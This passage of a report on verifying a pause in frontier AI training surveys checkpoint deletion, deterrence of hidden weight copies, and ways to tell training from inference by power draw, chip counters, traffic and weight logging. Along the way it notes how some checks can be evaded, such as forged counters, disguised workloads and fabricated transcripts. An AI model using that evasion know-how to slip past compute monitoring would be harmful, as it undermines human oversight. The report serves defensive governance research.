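| This device is erased | A proof of secure erasure, or the remains of the device | Copies on every other device |
| These listed copies are erased | An accurate list, and erasure or key destruction at every place on it | Copies missing from the list |
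| No copy exists anywhere | Knowledge of every device that could ever have received one | Anything that left unobserved |

Even the destruction of listed copies is awkward to verify, because a proof of secure erasure wipes a whole device and remote storage usually holds other projects' files. The developer would first have to move those files elsewhere, and could hide an encrypted checkpoint among them because encrypted files look like random data.

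The verifier also has to check that the developer is destroying the real checkpoints. One way is to record a hash of each checkpoint when the run saves it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the file changes. Before the developer deletes a file, the verifier can compare its hash with the recorded one, and a match shows that the file isn't a dummy. Training logs help the verifier check that the list of checkpoints is complete. If a run saved every 33 minutes, a missing entry is easy to spot and the developer has to explain it.

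A hash can't identify a rounded copy, however, because rounding changes almost every number. The verifier could instead keep a random sample of the weights. A million of them take up only 4 MB at four bytes each, and rounding barely changes their values, so a suspect model that matched the sample would almost certainly be a copy. Someone could defeat this check by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights without changing the output.

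Nobody can prove directly that no copy exists anywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. Finding one copy would disprove the claim that none exist, but a search that finds nothing could still have missed one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes computing hardware, which is physical and can be restricted, from data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. Saved weights are data, so a verifier has a better chance of controlling where they go than of finding them later.

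### What researchers propose for AI agreements

Recent proposals for checking compliance with international AI agreements focus on recording what a cluster produces and what leaves it, with deletion as a small part.

The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses weight tracking most directly. It describes a method in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, or a hash of it, and ideally sign it so that nobody can forge the record. An auditor could then ask the developer to account for every version of the model that the chips had held. The report rates the method as moderately feasible, within one to five years. It would show which versions existed, but not how many copies the developer made of each.

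*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND report, suggests making such records hard to withhold. Chips would periodically send out certificates and lose some functions if no confirmation came back in time. The report also notes that the weights are a cluster's main output at the end of training, so its connections to the outside world are a natural place to watch for copies.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a way to check what data has left a cluster. A device on each data cable between the cluster and the outside world computes hashes of all the traffic. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and require the developer to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without revealing the contents. If the developer had sent a 4 TB copy of the weights to a partner,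 it would have to produce the data or explain why it couldn't. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

The taps can't detect a disk that someone carries out of the building or a copy made before the taps were installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a version of the same proposal, excludes undeclared computing hardware from its scope, so its method would not detect a copy already on a secret cluster.

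*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, describes a fuller system. Developers would register hashes of all checkpoints with an independent body, taps would record the traffic, and guards, cameras or sensors would monitor who enters the building and which machines they touch. Memory wipes would add a further defence. These measures all depend on inspectors having access before the deletion order arrives.

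RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes keeping weights from leaving at all by dividing facilities into strictly separated parts, some joined by links that carry data in only one direction. The design is for running finished models. Training would be harder to confine this way because a large run constantly moves its state between chips and storage, and sometimes between sites.

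### How regulators have enforced deletion

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models, although much smaller ones. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

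Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and then had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The deletion terms didn't require a technical test of its machines. FTC orders usually let the agency demand records and interview staff, so a false statement could be discovered later, but the agency doesn't appear to have published any technical check of this deletion.

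The FTC used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and the products built from them. That requirement is the closest any of these orders comes to dealing with copies in a partner's cloud, but giving the instruction doesn't prove that the third parties obeyed it.

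These cases show that a deletion order can work as a legal promise. They are weak evidence for frontier models, because a secret copy of a finished frontier model would be worth far more to a company than a secret copy of a face-recognition model would have been to a photo app.

### Is a hidden copy worth keeping?

Deletion can't be verified as a matter of logic, and the files are small enough to make this a practical problem too. Someone could copy the weights over a network overnight. A 2 TB version fits on a pocket-sized drive and runs on a few dozen GPUs, which would be hard to notice among 100,000. Computer records are only partly reassuring. Monfared and colleagues note that even high-end GPUs such as the H100 have no sealed logging, and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge the chip's counters.

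Verification can still deter cheating without proving its absence. Cankaya takes this argument from cryptography, where a "covert adversary" is someone who would like to cheat but can't afford to get caught. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × C > G

Here p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. A developer that keeps a secret copy has to edit the storage logs, the access records and the list of checkpoints so that they all agree, and it has to keep everyone involved silent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also counts interviews and whistleblowers among its methods. If k people know about the copy and each has a chance r of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is:

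p = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If ten people know about a hidden copy and each has a 5% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is 40% after one year and 64% after two. These numbers are illustrative, and people who keep a secret together may not decide independently, but the calculation shows why a large company would struggle to hide a copy that it used. The benefit of keeping a copy also shrinks with time, because better training methods make an unfinished run cheaper to recreate.

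Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch in the records could come from a faulty bit in memory as easily as from cheating, which weakens deterrence because a cheater can blame a malfunction. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for investigating anomalies, and the verifier has to learn beforehand how often honest clusters produce them.

The deterrence argument is strongest for a company with thousands of employees, a lot to lose in court and records that go back to the start of the run. It is much weaker for a single engineer who took a disk home, since k is then one and the company may not know about the copy. Deterrence also offers little protection if a government helps the developer hide the copy, because C could then be close to zero.

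When monitoring starts matters as much as how good it is. An inspector who arrives with the deletion order can check every disk in the building but cannot tell whether someone moved a copy elsewhere the month before.

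## Can an outsider tell a paused cluster from one that is still training?

A hidden copy of an unfinished model can't improve without more training, which takes a lot of chips at frontier scale. An outsider who can't find every copy can therefore watch the chips instead. However, paused clusters are often still busy. OpenAI, for example, kept some of its models running through both of its 2026 pauses. The outsider has to distinguish training from a paused developer's other work, much of which is inference.

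Six signals could help.

| Signal | Idle | Inference | Synchronous pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Low and steady | Follows users' demand | High for weeks, with regular dips | Mostly like inference | Utility, or a verifier with a meter |
| Traffic between machines | Almost none | Mostly within the chips that hold one copy of the model | Across all the chips, every step | New weights to the rollout fleet, plus the trainer's own traffic | Operator, or a verifier with taps inside the building |
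| Storage writes | Almost none | Logs | A full checkpoint at regular intervals | Checkpoints and finished rollouts | Operator or storage supplier |
| Chip counters | Little activity | Uneven activity | High activity in a repeating pattern | Like inference on most chips | Whoever controls the servers |
| Job logs | No jobs | Long-lived serving jobs | One job on thousands of servers | Trainer, rollout and sandbox jobs | Operator or cloud provider |
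| Attestation (signed statements from the chips) | No program loaded | Serving program, fixed weights | Training program, changing weights | Both programs, changing weights | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker |

### Power at the site

Idle clusters are easy to recognize from their power draw. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of data-center power, puts idle draw at 20% to 25% of full power. At that level, Meta's 150 MW site would draw 30 to 38 MW, and the utility would see the drop throughout the pause.

 

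Training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, while demand for inference varies with user activity. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how inference chips shift between reading prompts (high power), generating text (lower power) and waiting.

A high, steady draw doesn't prove that a cluster is training, since bulk evaluations can look the same. It also says little about how much computation the chips did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power as:

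P = r × F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the power the chip uses regardless of F. A meter measures only P. On an Nvidia A100, r varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format, and an idle chip drew 63 to 96 W depending on what it had just been doing. In the worst case, a power reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. This can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use a faster number format.

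For a chip that its owner declares idle, with any hidden work in the common 16-bit format, their formula gives:

hidden share = 41.2 W / (0.76 × 10⁻¹² J × 312 × 10¹² per second) = 17%

The 41.2 W is the idle range plus an allowance for meter error, and the other two numbers are the lowest energy per operation and the chip's peak speed. The result is an upper limit on the hidden work because it assumes that this work consists of multiplying zeros, which no training run does.

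The pattern of the power draw says more than the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the regular dips that occur when synchronous chips stop computing to exchange gradients. Their method cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and searches for a frequency that stands out in frame after frame. The frequency may drift, because real runs speed up and slow down. Each possible path through the n frames gets a score:

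V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − drift) / n

L measures how much stronger the chosen frequency is than the others in a frame, and the drift term penalizes paths that jump between frequencies. In the paper's model, inference produces no persistent frequency, so even its best path scores low.

In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from one five-minute recording, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. Back-to-back recordings would therefore produce about three false alarms a day, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many recordings. A test that does this gave a false alarm within a day at only 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without a main training run. It also caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers tried. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed.

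The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing. The method searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it might detect steps as long as Meta's only through the shorter dips within them. If that fails, the verifier could use longer frames. Each frame would have to last more than five minutes to hold as many dips as a 16-second frame does at 1 Hz, and the whole recording would take about 100 minutes, which is feasible during a pause of several days.

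Some sites that aren't training would trigger the alarm, because bulk evaluations can repeat as regularly as training steps. At other sites, batteries that protect the grid would also hide the training signal by flattening the dips in power draw. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips.

### Power at a single chip

A probe on a chip's power cable gives a much clearer signal, but the verifier needs access to the hardware to install it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, along with 25 other workloads, including idling. Software trained on the recordings recognized training mainly by the optimizer update, a step absent from inference, when the chip waits on its memory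 and draws less power.

The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A detector trained without examples of the disguise being tested caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a training update.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the closest test to the case of a paused cluster. Its detector is trained only on permitted work, here idling and inference, and flags everything else. It detected training hidden among inference after a median of three seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms from many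 chips, which a large training run would probably cause.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the detector may raise alarms almost constantly, and the verifier will notice the mistake. If the operator trains during the recording, the detector can miss later training without the verifier noticing. Running a known training job as a test exposes some of these failures but not all, so the verifier has to supervise the recording.

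### Chip counters and job logs

Nvidia's GPUs report their activity, memory use, power, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine such counters once a second without slowing the chip or revealing the model. Their classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. A bigger problem is that the operator's software reads the counters and could report false values. The study assumes hardware that prevents this.

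Job logs would show when a large job ended and what ran on its servers next, but the operator keeps the logs and chooses the job names. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has separate records.

Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, released the logs of a university cluster, including the processor, memory and file-system use of its jobs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tested whether a minute of GPU readings could identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training. Accuracy was highest with readings from the middle of jobs and generally lower with readings from the first minute, perhaps because loading data looks much the same for every network. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the study doesn't test whether such readings can distinguish training from inference.

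| Study | Signal | Hardware | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPU readings | University cluster with 448 GPUs | 3,430 training jobs | Up to 93% accuracy in naming the network |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters | Nine GPU types, at most 8 GPUs at once | 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy, training or not |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe | One H200 | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy for training, inference or other work |
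| Kimpson | Current probe | One H200 | 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of recordings with training flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter | None (simulation) | 200 recordings of each kind per test | At least 96% of training runs caught |

The tests that compared training with inference on real chips used at most eight GPUs, far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and nobody has tried the site meter on a real data center. The two probe studies counted a five-second recording as training only if it contained a complete optimizer update. If each training step took 20 seconds, at most about a quarter of such recordings would contain a complete update, so a verifier at a frontier site would need longer recordings.

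### Traffic, storage writes and attestation

Network traffic is a strong sign of synchronous pre-training, because the whole cluster exchanges gradients at every step. Most of this traffic stays inside the building, so an outsider needs taps on the internal cables or the operator's own records. When a run spans several sites, the cables between them are easier to monitor. Low-communication training weakens the signal on those cables, since sites that combine results every 100 steps instead of every step send a hundredth of the data, which could pass for ordinary file transfers. The chips within each site still exchange gradients at every step.

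Storage writes are easier for a third party to notice. A run that saves a 24 TB checkpoint every 33 minutes writes about a petabyte a day, and Lockwood's study shows that a storage supplier can recognize such files. But the supplier sees only writes to its own storage, and large, regular writes can also be backups.

In attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. This could show that a chip has no training program loaded. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could report on only some of its machines unless the verifier knows which devices belong to the cluster and how they connect. Kimpson and colleagues' paper on covert compute says that the protected counters and signed monitoring software such verification would require don't yet exist.

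### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Generating a rollout is inference, and rollouts take up most of the resources in a reinforcement-learning run. Most of the chips would therefore look as if they were serving customers. The smaller number of chips in the trainer run backward passes and optimizer updates, but the updates are rare. INTELLECT-3's training run took 1,500 seconds per step, so a random five-second recording would have about a 0.3% chance of capturing an update.

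Whether the weights change is a better clue. A service for customers can run the same weights for weeks, whereas INTELLECT-3's rollout fleet would have loaded new ones about 58 times a day. Each time, the trainer has to send the whole model, or the changes to it, to every group of rollout machines. A verifier who can check whether the weights stay the same can therefore tell a customer service from a training run, even if every chip appears to be doing inference.

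### Logging weights and re-running training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that records the weights directly:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, including its data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask the developer which run produced each one.
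4. A cluster that both sides trust re-runs a few short segments of the transcript and checks that the results match closely.

The scheme could also check a pause. Any weights that a chip logged after the halt should match a model that existed before it. If a share q of the chips kept training, each chip logs f snapshots a day, and inspectors examine s chips after t days, Shavit's formula gives the chance of catching at least one:

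p = 1 − [1 − q × (1 − e^(−ft))]^s

The table uses his figure of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

| Share of chips still training | Chips to inspect after 1 day, for a 90% chance | After 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 3 |
| 10% | 241 | 34 |
| 1% | 2,419 | 344 |

The number barely depends on the size of the cluster, so checking one site would take little work. Checking the whole world is harder: Shavit estimates that catching any run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Developers would also have to store many checkpoints and pay for the re-runs.

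The scheme assumes secure chips and a complete list of their owners. The main objection is that a developer might invent a transcript that ends in the right weights. Nobody has a provably secure defence against this. Shavit replies that the developer has to submit its transcript without knowing which tests the inspectors will use. Chips could also log a hash of the planned training data in advance, but that doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during the run.

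### Re-running samples of inference

If a developer claims that its chips only serve users, a verifier can pick logged requests at random and run them again on trusted machines with the same weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a version of this check that requires the model's output to be exactly repeatable.

If 1% of the log were false, 300 random requests would expose it with a probability of 95%:

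1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The re-runs need little computing power, but the verifier needs a trusted cluster that holds the developer's weights and some of its users' requests. The main objection is that matching answers prove the declared work took place but don't rule out other work on the same chips. Power readings can partly address this. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that if the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator is subject to several further restrictions, the hidden work a power meter can't rule out falls from 116% of capacity to 5.9%.

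Rollouts would pass this test because they are genuine inference. The verifier therefore also has to check that every request in the log used the same weights.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that there is less to detect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes fixing chips into pods with fast links inside and very slow links outside, or setting an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect.

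Suppose a developer trains a two-trillion-weight model on pods of 128 chips, and the links between pods carry 2 GB per second. Exchanging 4 TB of gradients would take at least 2,000 seconds, 100 times as long as a normal 20-second step. The slow links would not affect running the finished model, because its 4 TB of weights fit on 50 chips with 80 GB each, in one pod.

Such limits would work only if regulators could build them into the chips or the network equipment, and they would also slow permitted training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the main objection, that low-communication training needs only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. It recommends using the limits only alongside methods that track total computation.

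Keeping pods small partly answers the objection, because each site in a low-communication run normally needs a full copy of the training state. A pod of 128 chips with 80 GB each has about 10 TB of memory, less than half of the 24 TB this model needs. But 128 of Nvidia's B200 chips, with 192 GB each, could just hold the state, though with too little memory left to train. Pods would therefore have to shrink as chips gained memory. The limits would also slow reinforcement learning less, because its steps take minutes or hours and leave more time for each exchange of data.

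### Combining the checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, some on the chips, some off them and some relying on people, such as whistleblower programs. A power sensor still works if someone has tampered with a chip, and an employee can report a site that has no sensors. Using several layers costs more and gives inspectors more access, so developers may object that it exposes their secrets. To protect those secrets, Shavit proposes submitting hashes first and re-running the work on a trusted cluster with no outside connections, so that inspectors learn only whether the checks passed.

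Many chips already in use lack the security features that logging requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If a pause were announced today, inspectors would have to rely mainly on site visits, power meters, interviews, and records from storage suppliers and cloud providers.
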